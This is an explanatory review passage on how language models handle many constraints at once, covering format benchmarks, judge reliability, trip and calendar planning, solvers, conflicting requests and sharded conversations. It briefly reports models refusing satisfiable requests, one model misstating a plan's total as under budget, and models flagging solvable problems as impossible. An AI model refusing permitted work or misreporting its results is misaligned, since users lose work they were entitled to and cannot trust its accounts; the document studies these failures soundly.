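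GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, declined gradually, as the average did. The average alone could have hidden a sudden drop at a different point in each model. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of individual constraints when there was one, 92.9% when there were three, 85.8% when there were six and 80.2% when there were eight. If failures were independent, it would satisfy the whole request 80% of the time with three constraints, 40% with six and 17% with eight. Success on whole requests can therefore fall steeply without a threshold at which the model suddenly gets worse. Vasileva also explains the collapse as the product of many imperfect success rates.

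Compounding explains only part of the drop, because models also got worse at each single constraint as constraints were added. Averaged over all models, the constraint-level rate fell from 70.7% with one constraint to 29.2% with twelve. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure, such as an exact number of sentences, as for rules about particular words or letters. Models still obeyed a ban on a single word 87.4% of the time when there were eight or more constraints. ComplexIF shows no such decline, but its filter could be hiding one by leaving easier constraints in the larger tasks.

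Some of the decline may come from the test itself. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, including any visible reasoning, and Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable requests were refusals to answer. Models also had to put their final answer between two markers so that the program could find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this only 47% of the time, and when it didn't, the program checked its whole output.

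These problems tend to make all the constraints in an answer fail together. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent because the correlation between pairs of constraints averaged only 0.067. But at eight constraints, the observed joint success rate was 5.7%. If failures were independent, the average success rate of 40.7% per constraint would give a joint rate below 0.1%, and using each model's own rate would give about 1.5%. Even weak correlations add up because eight constraints form 28 pairs.

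### Reasoning, planning and second attempts

Reasoning before answering helps models a lot with format constraints. Xu and colleagues found that turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's task-level score from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Going from the 4B model to the 27B model without reasoning added only about 7 points. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Reasoning also increased the 9B and 27B Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per response to between 5,300 and 6,100.

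Reasoning helped less consistently on AdvancedIF, whose criteria are mostly semantic. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% with reasoning and 60.9% with minimal reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.7% and 74.5%. A model can count sentences or revise a draft while it reasons, which should help more with exact formats than with tone, although these tests don't isolate that effect.

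Simply telling a model to plan first doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Vasileva tried this on three models and found no consistent improvement over a control prompt of the same length. Asking the models to check and revise their answers raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 11.5, but had no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus's.

Generating several answers and keeping any that pass also helps. If a model has a 20% chance of satisfying a request, five independent attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. In Vasileva's tests, five attempts gave about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts. The answers were almost always different, but they tended to fail on the same requests. An assistant can also use this method only if it can tell which answer passes.

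Xu and colleagues found no sign that models forgot constraints over four to ten user turns. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those from just before the final answer, and longer conversations were no harder. This may be because a strong model wrote the earlier assistant turns, which often follow the rules already, as in the poem task. The model under test can copy these examples, which might not be there if it had written the earlier turns itself and made mistakes. Accuracy does fall in tests with 50-turn conversations.

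### How well judges check single constraints

The semantic scores also depend on the judge. When three LLM judges graded the same ComplexIF answers, the average task-level score was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. All three ranked the models in almost the same order, so a single judge can compare models fairly well, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

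Any two of these judges gave the same verdict on 93 to 95% of the criteria they graded. However, about 90% of criteria pass, so two judges who passed that many at random would agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. Small error rates on single criteria also lead to larger error rates on whole answers, because one wrong rejection fails the answer. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria, independently, will fail 13% of perfect answers that have seven criteria.

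Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 653 constraints, each labelled as met, partly met or not met. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85.8% of the time. But people had labelled 555 of the constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%.

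The judges are still of some use, because they catch some failures that an automatic "yes" would miss. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages an accuracy measure across the three labels and so gives the rare labels as much weight as the common one. Always answering "yes" would score 0.31, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.64. Judges did worst on partly met constraints, which they marked as met more often than as partly met. Over five runs with some randomness, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 2.9% of constraints, GPT-5.2 on 9.5% and the small model Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%.

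Checking answers with a program also produces errors. When Vasileva checked an earlier version of the constraint test, about 10% of the recorded failures were doubtful. Some models had avoided the letter j throughout an essay, then added a note saying they had not used "j", which the program counted as a violation. Vasileva corrected many of these problems before the final analysis. Programs can also pass answers that should fail. In 82% of the answers that passed a rule about including code blocks, the blocks were empty.

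### From format constraints to ordinary requests

Few people ask for every nth word in French, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints seem contrived and that many real constraints are hard to check. Strange rules are still useful for testing because a model is less likely to have been trained on them and a program can score them easily. They also test whether a model can follow rules exactly, which matters when other software has to read the answer, since one misplaced character can make a file unusable.

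These tests don't reliably predict how often an assistant will fail an everyday request. Most of the dinner request's constraints are closer to ComplexIF's semantic criteria than to its format constraints, and models met the semantic criteria more than twice as often. But those criteria are still artificial, and the constraints in these tests rarely trade off against each other, as a lower budget and better ingredients do.

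Models that handle formats well also tend to follow semantic instructions well. The rankings of the 14 models on ComplexIF's format tasks and semantic tasks have a correlation of 0.92. Exceptions include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came sixth on format tasks and third on semantic tasks.

Failures compound in ordinary requests too, but much less when each constraint is easy. A model that meets each of five constraints 98% of the time, independently, gets all five right 90% of the time. In larger projects, the number of constraints can be much higher. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with an average of eight tasks and 74 constraints. A model that met each of 74 constraints 99% of the time would satisfy all of them less than half the time if its failures were independent.

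The absolute scores are likely to become outdated quickly. All 14 models in ComplexIF came out before autumn 2026, and newer ones may well do better. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 fully satisfied 64.2% of requests and GPT-5.2 satisfied 18.8%, although some of that difference is because the older model refused more often.

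## Tests of plans whose constraints interact or conflict

The parts of a plan depend on each other more than format rules do, because they share a budget or a calendar. Removing a comma to satisfy a format rule, for example, rarely breaks a rule about the closing phrase. Suppose the assistant plans the dinner for ten as soup (40 euros), baked salmon (90), boiled potatoes (30) and an almond cake (30). The cook gets home at five, which leaves two hours of oven time before seven, and the salmon and cake need different temperatures.

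| Plan | Total cost | Oven time | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 190 euros | 60 minutes | No nuts |
| Lemon tart (45 euros) replaces the almond cake | 205 euros | 80 minutes | Under 200 euros |
| Roast chicken (60 euros) replaces the salmon | 175 euros | 150 minutes | Ready by seven |
| Chicken stew (60 euros), cooked on the hob, replaces the roast | 175 euros | 60 minutes | None |

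Each change fixes the problem it targets, but the first two each cause a new one. The assistant therefore has to recheck the whole plan after every change. It may also have to replace a dish that had nothing wrong with it, as it did with the salmon.

### Trips and calendars

Most tests of this kind involve planning a trip. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. An agent plans each trip by searching a database of nearly four million entries, including flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan passes only if it meets the user's stated constraints, such as a budget or a type of cuisine, and eight common-sense ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The researchers based each budget on the cost of a plan written by a person, so there was little money to spare. GPT-4 produced a passing plan for 0.6% of requests, and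 the other four models tested produced none. Those models are now long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to compare planning methods.

*WorldTravel* (2026) argues that an agent can solve many such trips one piece at a time. Its own 150 trips, in five European cities, include museum tours and restaurant bookings with fixed start times. The main constraint linking one activity to the next is:

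s<sub>j</sub> ≥ f<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>ij</sub> + δ<sub>j</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the time one activity ends, τ<sub>ij</sub> is the travel time to the next, δ<sub>j</sub> is the time allowed for queues and security, and s<sub>j</sub> is when the next activity starts. A late start in the morning can therefore disrupt the rest of the day. The researchers also blocked some time slots, often leaving only one valid itinerary.

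GPT-5.2, the best of ten models, produced a workable schedule for 32.7% of the trips, even though it broke only 22% of the individual timing constraints. Five people who tried a sample of 30 trips succeeded 77.9% of the time. When GPT-5.2 read the booking information from screenshots instead of text, its success rate fell to 19.3%.

On the 30 trips with the most fixed start times, the researchers also gave the models a structured list of every opening hour, time slot and travel time. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 36.7% of these trips with or without the list, so its main difficulty was *search* (finding a combination of choices that works) rather than collecting the facts. It scored slightly higher on these trips than on the full set, which suggests that fixed start times alone don't make a trip hard. The number of timing constraints mattered more. Average success across models was 36.3% with six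 or seven constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trips, using an invented but consistent database. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a perfect plan for 46.2% of the trips, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. Interacting constraints explain little of GPT-5.6's shortfall. Its schedules were physically possible on 86.3% of trips, and it did about as well or better on budgets and on requests for particular hotels or sights. It failed mostly on needs the traveller hadn't stated, fully meeting them on only 46.3% of the trips that had any.

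Newer models can solve some planning problems almost perfectly when they have all the facts. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 problems in Bangla about everyday tasks such as clinic appointments, ferry journeys and shopping on a budget. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 98.7% of them at low reasoning effort. In one of its few mistakes, it scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the patient had to wait 45. The smaller GPT-6 Luna solved 85.1%, and its success at producing correct plans fell from 96.0% on easy problems to 69.0% on those with more than 20 constraints and relevant facts. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B solved 30.9% without reasoning and 80.3% with it. Such a high score from an open model of this size suggests that these problems are easier than *WorldTravel*'s, so the contrast with GPT-5.2 isn't due to progress alone.

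A model can break a task into parts and still violate the constraints on each part. *JUST A RATHER VERY INTELLIGENT SPOKEN AGENT* (Chen and Chen, 2026) introduces JarvisBench, which uses 34 long tasks involving tools such as email, calendars and files. In one task, the agent had to rearrange a week of meetings to fit in the most important ones, while respecting lunch breaks, people's absences and a daily limit on meetings. GPT-5.5, which Chen and Chen describe as generally good at breaking tasks down, scored zero on this task; it produced valid calendar files but booked people when they were unavailable.

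In a second run, another model, Jarvis, monitored the agent's work and intervened at signs of trouble. It prompted GPT-5.5 to read all the relevant constraints, convert time zones explicitly and leave restricted entries alone. GPT-5.5 then rebuilt its scheduling program, checked the result and got full marks. This is a single case, and without another unadvised run for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the improvement was luck. Across all 34 tasks, Jarvis raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.5% to 58.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 64.0% to 75.8%, partly by relaying short pieces of advice from a simulated expert.

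### Draft, check and repair

One way to enforce constraints is to make the checking a separate step:

1. The model lists every active constraint.
2. It drafts a plan.
3. A program, or another model, checks the draft against each constraint.
4. The model receives the list of failures and revises the plan, which then goes back to step 3 until it passes or the attempts run out.

In the dinner example, checking the plan after the first revision would show that the lemon tart had put it 5 euros over budget. An assistant that checked only for nuts would miss the overrun.

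*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports TravelPlanner results for LLM-Modulo, an earlier system that sends a model's drafts to external checkers and returns their criticisms. The early reasoning model o1-preview passed 10% of the time on its own, even with all the necessary information supplied, and 65% of the time with LLM-Modulo. GPT-4-Turbo reached only 20% with LLM-Modulo, so the benefit of good feedback depends on the model's ability to use it.

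Other systems divide the work among several agents. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) plans trips with a hierarchy of agents. It passed 36.8% of TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for ReAct, a standard method in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) combines specialised agents with a fixed scoring formula that guides repeated revisions. It reports improvements over ReAct of 10% on budgets and 25% on a wider set of constraints. Both comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from checking.

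If the model has added up the prices wrong, a program can give it the correct total. A model that checks its own work can repeat its original mistake, which may be why self-checking gave GPT-5.5 only a small gain in Vasileva's test of format constraints. But a program can check only the constraints on the list, so if the model omits the allergy in step 1, the almond cake will pass.

### Translating the request for a solver

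The model can also leave the search to a *solver*, a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy a set of formal constraints, or proves that none exist. In Hao and colleagues' system, the language model turns the request into a list of steps in plain English, such as "set the total cost below the budget", then translates each step into code. The solver runs the code, and the model explains the result in ordinary language.

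For the dinner, the formal version might include these constraints:

- price(starter) + price(main) + price(side) + price(dessert) < 200
- contains_nuts(d) = false, for every dish d
- finish(d) ≤ 19:00, for every dish d
- oven_start(b) ≥ oven_end(a) or oven_start(a) ≥ oven_end(b), for every two baked dishes a and b

The solver applies all of these together, so it wouldn't fix the nut problem by going over budget. But it needs a price, an ingredient list and a cooking time for every dish. A constraint such as "make it feel festive" would have to be expressed as something the solver can calculate, or left to the language model.

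This system passed 93.9% of the TravelPlanner test requests. Its prompts contained three worked examples from the benchmark, which helped prepare it for the types of constraint in the test. But it also found the best solution 89.0% of the time on average in four new kinds of problem, including task allocation and the travelling salesman problem, without examples from them.

If the translation is right, a solver of this type will find a valid plan whenever one exists, unless it runs out of time (Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per request). Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the translation. If a model leaves out the nut constraint, the solver's plan will provably satisfy the other constraints but may violate that one. GPT-5.5 may have failed in a similar way on its first attempt at the calendar, since it could write a scheduling program but needed a reminder to read the constraints.

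Translation can be fragile even for reasoning models. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. The extra sentence consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models, which were tested both as planners and as translators into four formal languages.

### Requests that cannot be satisfied

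Sometimes no plan can meet every constraint. If the user insists on the soup, potatoes, salmon and lemon tart, the dinner costs 205 euros, which is over the 200-euro limit. The assistant should notice this, explain which constraints conflict and let the user choose what to change.

Recent models are good at recognising impossible problems when the task tells them that "impossible" is a possible answer. *TREK* includes 267 impossible trips, which require a flight or place that doesn't exist or have a budget below the minimum cost. GPT-5.6 refused and gave the right type of reason for 97.0% of them. The impossible problems in *BANGLAPLAN* are often almost solvable. In one, a student needs 10 minutes to print an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then 25 minutes to travel. She can reach the gate in time if it closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 99.6% of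 the impossible problems. The only one it missed had a budget of 61,799 Bangladeshi taka. The model's plan cost one taka more than that, but the model reported the total as 60,300.

A model can also score well on impossible problems by calling too many problems impossible. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 64.1% of the impossible problems, but it also called 41.0% of the solvable ones impossible.

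Models mention conflicts much less often when they aren't asked to look for them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added constraints to 100 text instructions, such as requests for emails and stories, that contradicted existing ones. For example, an email had to contain exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 84.9%. (F1 counts both missed conflicts and false alarms, and a model that always answered yes would score about 67%.) But when GPT-4o was given instructions with one or two conflicts and not asked about them, it answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

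Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification. It scored 87.3% when asked directly whether instructions contained a conflict. Its detailed scores imply that it caught nearly every conflict but also reported one in about a quarter of the instructions that had none. An assistant that raised every conflict it suspected would therefore ask many needless questions. This happened when He and colleagues added a prompt telling models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of single conflicts, but also about 40% of the instructions without any.

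When models did not point out that two constraints contradicted each other, they were more likely to follow the later one. This is often right in a conversation, where a later message may be a deliberate change, but a user who puts both constraints in a single message may not have noticed the contradiction.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *VCIFBench*, found that models pointed out conflicts even less often in instructions about videos. They wrote 100 instructions, each with two or three constraints that could not all be met, although removing any one would make the rest possible. One instruction required a description to mention the visible ingredients but use nouns only for people and utensils. Only 60 of the 1,000 responses from ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, pointed out a conflict, and 54 identified all the constraints involved.

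Poor video understanding doesn't fully explain why models missed the conflicts. Among 152 well-formed responses that described the video accurately, 94.1% still attempted the task without recognising the conflict, and most met a convenient subset of the constraints. In 23 of the 25 cases where a model clearly chose between including something and leaving it out, it included it. These tests were about the wording of answers, but the same preference would be dangerous if it extended to ingredients a user is allergic to.

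A solver can help explain a conflict as well as detect it. When Hao and colleagues' solver finds no valid plan, it returns a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The language model uses that set to look up alternatives and suggest a change, such as a different destination or a larger budget. The user can accept, refuse or state a preference, and the solver tries again. The researchers tested this on two sets of impossible trip requests, one of 39 and one of 12, under several patterns of user response. The system reached a workable plan for an average of 81.6% of requests in one set and 91.7% in the other.

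*TravelPlanner*-style tests often fix in advance which constraint to relax. *TravelEval* (2026), for instance, brings an over-budget reference plan within budget by dropping some of the user's preferences. But a user who wants the salmon might happily pay another 5 euros. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) leaves this choice to the user. Its software gives the language model each smallest set of conflicting goals and the goals the user could drop to resolve every conflict. With the soup and potatoes fixed, the dinner has one such set: salmon, lemon tart and a total under 200 euros. The assistant can then explain that any two of these are possible together and ask which one the user would give up.

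## Simulations that reveal a request piece by piece

A user who wants a dinner for ten may mention the nut allergy only after the assistant has suggested an almond cake. The conversation then contains all the information that a complete first message would have, but it also contains a menu that breaks a constraint. Laban and colleagues measured how much harm this does in an experiment first released in May 2025. They compared models' answers to complete requests with answers in sharded conversations, where the same request arrives in pieces.

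### Cutting up a request

One of the requests is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The sharded version has five pieces:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
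4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

If the pieces arrive in this order, the problem looks complete after the fourth, and the answer seems to be three hours. The last piece changes the answer, so a model that has already answered has to recalculate.

The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. A language model drafted the pieces. Laban and colleagues then dropped any request if performance on it fell below 80% of its original level when all the pieces came in one message. Two of the researchers checked the rest by hand.

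In most of the tests, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole request and picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so if the assistant asks how fast Jay works, it should reply with the third piece. Nobody tells the assistant that more details are coming. After each reply, software checks whether the assistant has given an answer and scores any answer it finds. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. The assistant therefore gets several chances in a sharded conversation but only one with a complete request.

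Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 requests per task. They ran each request ten times per model in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows their published scores averaged across the models.

| Task | Complete request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
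| Calling software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solving a maths problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Writing a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The middle column controls for the rewording. Models kept about 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces at once, so most of the loss in the last column comes from spreading the request over several turns. The researchers had already removed the requests where rewording hurt performance most, so the control can't show that rewording is harmless in general. The comparison is still fair because the sharded conversations used the same requests.

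The paper gives several figures for the loss. Its main figure, an average loss of 39%, is relative to each model's score on complete requests. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. The averages in the table are lower, falling from about 66 to 39, but the drop of 26 points is nearly the same. The opening illustration in the preprint by Laban and colleagues gives 35%, which the conference version changes to 39%. The 35 may originally have been the drop in points on the first four tasks, where the average falls from 84 to 49, but that is a guess.

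### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model always does a bit worse, or that it sometimes does as well as before and sometimes fails badly. To separate these, Laban and colleagues calculate three measures from the scores S of repeated runs on one request:

- Average performance = the mean of S
- *Aptitude* = the 90th percentile of S
- *Unreliability* = the 90th percentile of S − the 10th percentile of S

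Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one. Here are three invented sets of ten scores, sorted from worst to best:

| Scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 70, 70 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

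If the first row is a model's performance on a complete request, the second and third rows show equally large drops in average performance. The drop in the second row comes from lower aptitude, and the drop in the third comes mostly from lower reliability.

The real results look more like the third row. On average, sharding lowered aptitude by about 12 points (16%) and raised unreliability by about 26 points (112%), from 23.5 to 49.9. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because unreliability started from a lower level. With complete requests, stronger models were generally more reliable, and unreliability ranged from 13 to 49 points. In sharded conversations, it was between 44 and 63 points for every model.

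Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lose reliability, not ability, but this is partly due to how they define the terms. The first four tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. If a model solves a request in all ten runs when the request is complete and in six when it is sharded, the model's aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. One could equally say that the model got worse at the task. The finding is still useful in practice, because a model that succeeds on some runs may succeed if the user starts again.

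A complete request is identical in all ten runs, but when the request is revealed piece by piece, the simulated user can choose different pieces and words each time. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from the simulated user.

The researchers tested how unreliability changes with *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. They varied it for both the assistant and the simulated user, with 20 runs on each of 40 requests. Lowering only the simulated user's temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 points and GPT-4o's from 41.0 to 35.8.

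The temperature test was mainly meant to show whether a less random assistant would be more reliable. With complete requests, lowering the assistant's temperature from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 16.0 to 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o. In sharded conversations with the user's temperature left at 1, the same change cut GPT-4o's unreliability only from 41.0 to 31.8 and didn't reduce GPT-4o-mini's at all. Even with both temperatures at 0, each model still had about 30 points of unreliability. Language models are not perfectly repeatable at temperature 0, and Laban and colleagues suggest that one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

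### Why models get lost

One of the simulated conversations shows how this can go wrong. The user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what they are. Instead of asking, the model invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates their calories. Over the next five messages, the user explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a full-sized one, and that a full-sized cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a full-sized blueberry muffin has 450. The right total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories. The model spends part of the conversation revising the pastries it invented, and its last answer is 45,000, which covers only the muffins.

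Laban and colleagues propose four causes, each with some evidence from the simulations. One is that models answer too early. In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Early guesses probably do harm, but this comparison may exaggerate how much. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a successful first attempt always comes on the last turn. If the researchers counted progress in actual turns, these successes would all land in the last group, however early they came.

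Models also seem to build on their earlier answers when they should discard them. Answers got longer over a sharded conversation, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even correct programs were 27% longer (850 characters versus 668). This fits the idea that models keep parts of earlier guesses, though length alone can't prove it.

A third proposed cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each turn brings new documents and the model has to cite its sources, so the citations show which turns it used. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. The effect was milder in stronger models.

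The last cause is wordiness, since longer replies leave more room for assumptions. Laban and colleagues compared conversations by the same model about the same request, which rules out hard requests getting longer replies as the explanation. The fifth of conversations with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. The gap was wider for database queries, at 43.8 against 31.3. For tool use, though, the shortest replies did worst. A model may also write more because it is already confused.

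The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were about a third longer than those of models that didn't reason first.

All of this evidence is correlational. To show that a model's earlier answers cause the loss, an experiment would have to change or remove those answers while keeping the user's messages the same.

### Splitting a request in two

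Few users give their requirements one at a time over eight messages. Laban and colleagues therefore took 31 requests with eight pieces each and merged pieces to create versions with two to eight pieces. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all the versions.

Splitting a request into just two pieces made the models much less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with everything in one message to 49 with two pieces, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little, and that users can avoid the problem only by giving everything at once.

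The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, reaching 71 points with eight pieces. Its 10th-percentile score was 81 with one piece, 38 with two and 19 with eight, so bad runs became much worse as the pieces got smaller. These requests were also more complex than most in the main experiment, which typically had three to five pieces. Leaving out half of an eight-piece request is still a large omission, and forgetting one small detail may cause much less trouble.

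The type of task matters too. When Laban and colleagues had the same two models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither did worse than with the whole document. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the complete text and 40.9 with the pieces. A model can translate each new pair of sentences and add it to the end, but a late detail about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. The dinner plan is more like the snowball problem, since a new allergy can affect the menu, the budget and the cooking times.

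### Repeating what the user said

If models lose track of information from several turns, repeating it might help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In *recap*, the user ends the sharded conversation by telling the assistant that its earlier answers were wrong and listing every piece again. In *snowball*, each new message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds one.

The share of the gap that each method recovers is its improvement over the sharded score divided by the difference between the complete and sharded scores. For GPT-4o-mini with snowball, this is (61.8 − 50.4) / (86.8 − 50.4), or 31%.

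| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded with recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Sharded with snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Gap recovered by recap | 44% | 52% |
| Gap recovered by snowball | 31% | 18% |

Laban and colleagues write that snowball recovers 15 to 20% of the loss. That is right for GPT-4o but too low for GPT-4o-mini.

Recap works better, but it also gives the model an extra attempt, which may account for some of the gain. Snowball is more practical, because software could add the earlier messages at every turn without knowing which turn is the last. Both methods leave the assistant's earlier answers in the conversation, which may be why they score so far below a complete request. GPT-4o scores 14 points lower with recap than in the control, even though the control gives it the same information, listed in a fresh conversation.

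The researchers told GPT-4o, in a sentence added to its instructions, that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. This raised its average score only slightly, from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose by 7 points on programming but fell by 6 on tool use.

Laban and colleagues recommend that users start a new conversation when one goes badly and put all the requirements in the first message. They suggest asking the assistant to list everything the user has said so far, then pasting the list into the new chat. The control supports this advice if the list is accurate, but an assistant that has misunderstood the request may add its own assumptions, so the user should check the list first. Software can do something similar without a new chat. The mediator that Liu and colleagues propose rewrites the conversation as a single request, and *MT-OSC* (Singh,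 Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the chat history, which also reduces delay and cost.

### Is the simulated user too easy or too hard?

The simulated user almost never objects to a wrong assumption. In the pastry conversation, a real person would probably have said straight away that there was no croissant. The simulated user gives the next fact instead, and the model could reasonably treat this as a sign that its pastries are fine. Laban and colleagues saw a few corrections, but the simulator's instructions didn't encourage them.

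They argue that their test is still easier than real use. The simulated user never gets frustrated or gives up, and always supplies everything the model needs by the end. The first message always makes the goal clear, and the scoring counts the best of several answers. The Decoder reports that Laban also expects performance to drop more when users change their minds partway through, which the simulated user never does.

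These are good reasons to think that some real conversations go worse, but they don't account for corrections. A user who objects to the croissant in the second turn could prevent most of the later errors. The experiment comes closest to testing this with Recap, where the final message says that the earlier answers were wrong, and the models recovered only about half of the gap. But that correction comes at the end, when the conversation is already full of mistakes, and it doesn't say what was wrong. We therefore still don't know whether the test overstates or understates the loss in ordinary use, and finding out would take real people or more lifelike simulators.

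Another complaint is that people don't reveal one fact per message. Laban and colleagues reply that they edited the pieces by hand to sound like things a user might say, that the simulator picks whichever piece fits the conversation, and that two pieces are enough to produce the effect. This answer is fairly convincing for complex requests. It doesn't cover languages other than English or creative writing, which they left out because it is hard to score.

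The simulator's mistakes seem to matter little. The researchers read a sample of conversations and judged about 98% of them valid despite occasional errors, such as a message that revealed two pieces at once.

### Training models to wait

If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, it faces no penalty for guessing at every turn. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, therefore added a reward for *abstaining*, or saying that the problem can't be solved yet.

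Their method uses reinforcement learning on simulated sharded conversations:

1. The model first practises on complete problems, which sets a baseline for its reward.
2. It then gets problems in two pieces. Once its average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, it moves on to three pieces, and so on up to five.
3. In about 10% of these conversations, some pieces never arrive. The model earns 1 point for abstaining at the end and nothing for any other reply. In the rest, it earns 1 point for a correct final answer.
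4. After the five-piece stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

The gradual increase in difficulty is the *curriculum*. A model that starts on long conversations rarely gets anything right, so it has few rewards to learn from.

The researchers trained three small models on maths and programming problems and tested them on four of Laban's tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its performance when a request was split across a conversation instead of given all at once. After training, it kept 75.1%. Its score on database queries, which were not in the training data, rose from 46.1 to 63.2. When the conversation ended with pieces still missing, it detected this 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro left its retained performance almost unchanged at 62.7%, which is unsurprising because Gemini 2.5 Pro also gets lost in these conversations.

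The share of unsolvable conversations has to be right. The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Unsolvable conversations in training | Performance kept when sharded | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When training includes no unsolvable conversations, the model improves somewhat but becomes even less likely to detect missing information. When half the conversations are unsolvable, it learns to abstain from nearly everything, which is an easy but useless strategy. Even the best version has only learned to say that it can't answer yet, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it asks a useful question. An assistant that waits for every detail might also irritate a user who wanted a rough first draft of the dinner plan.

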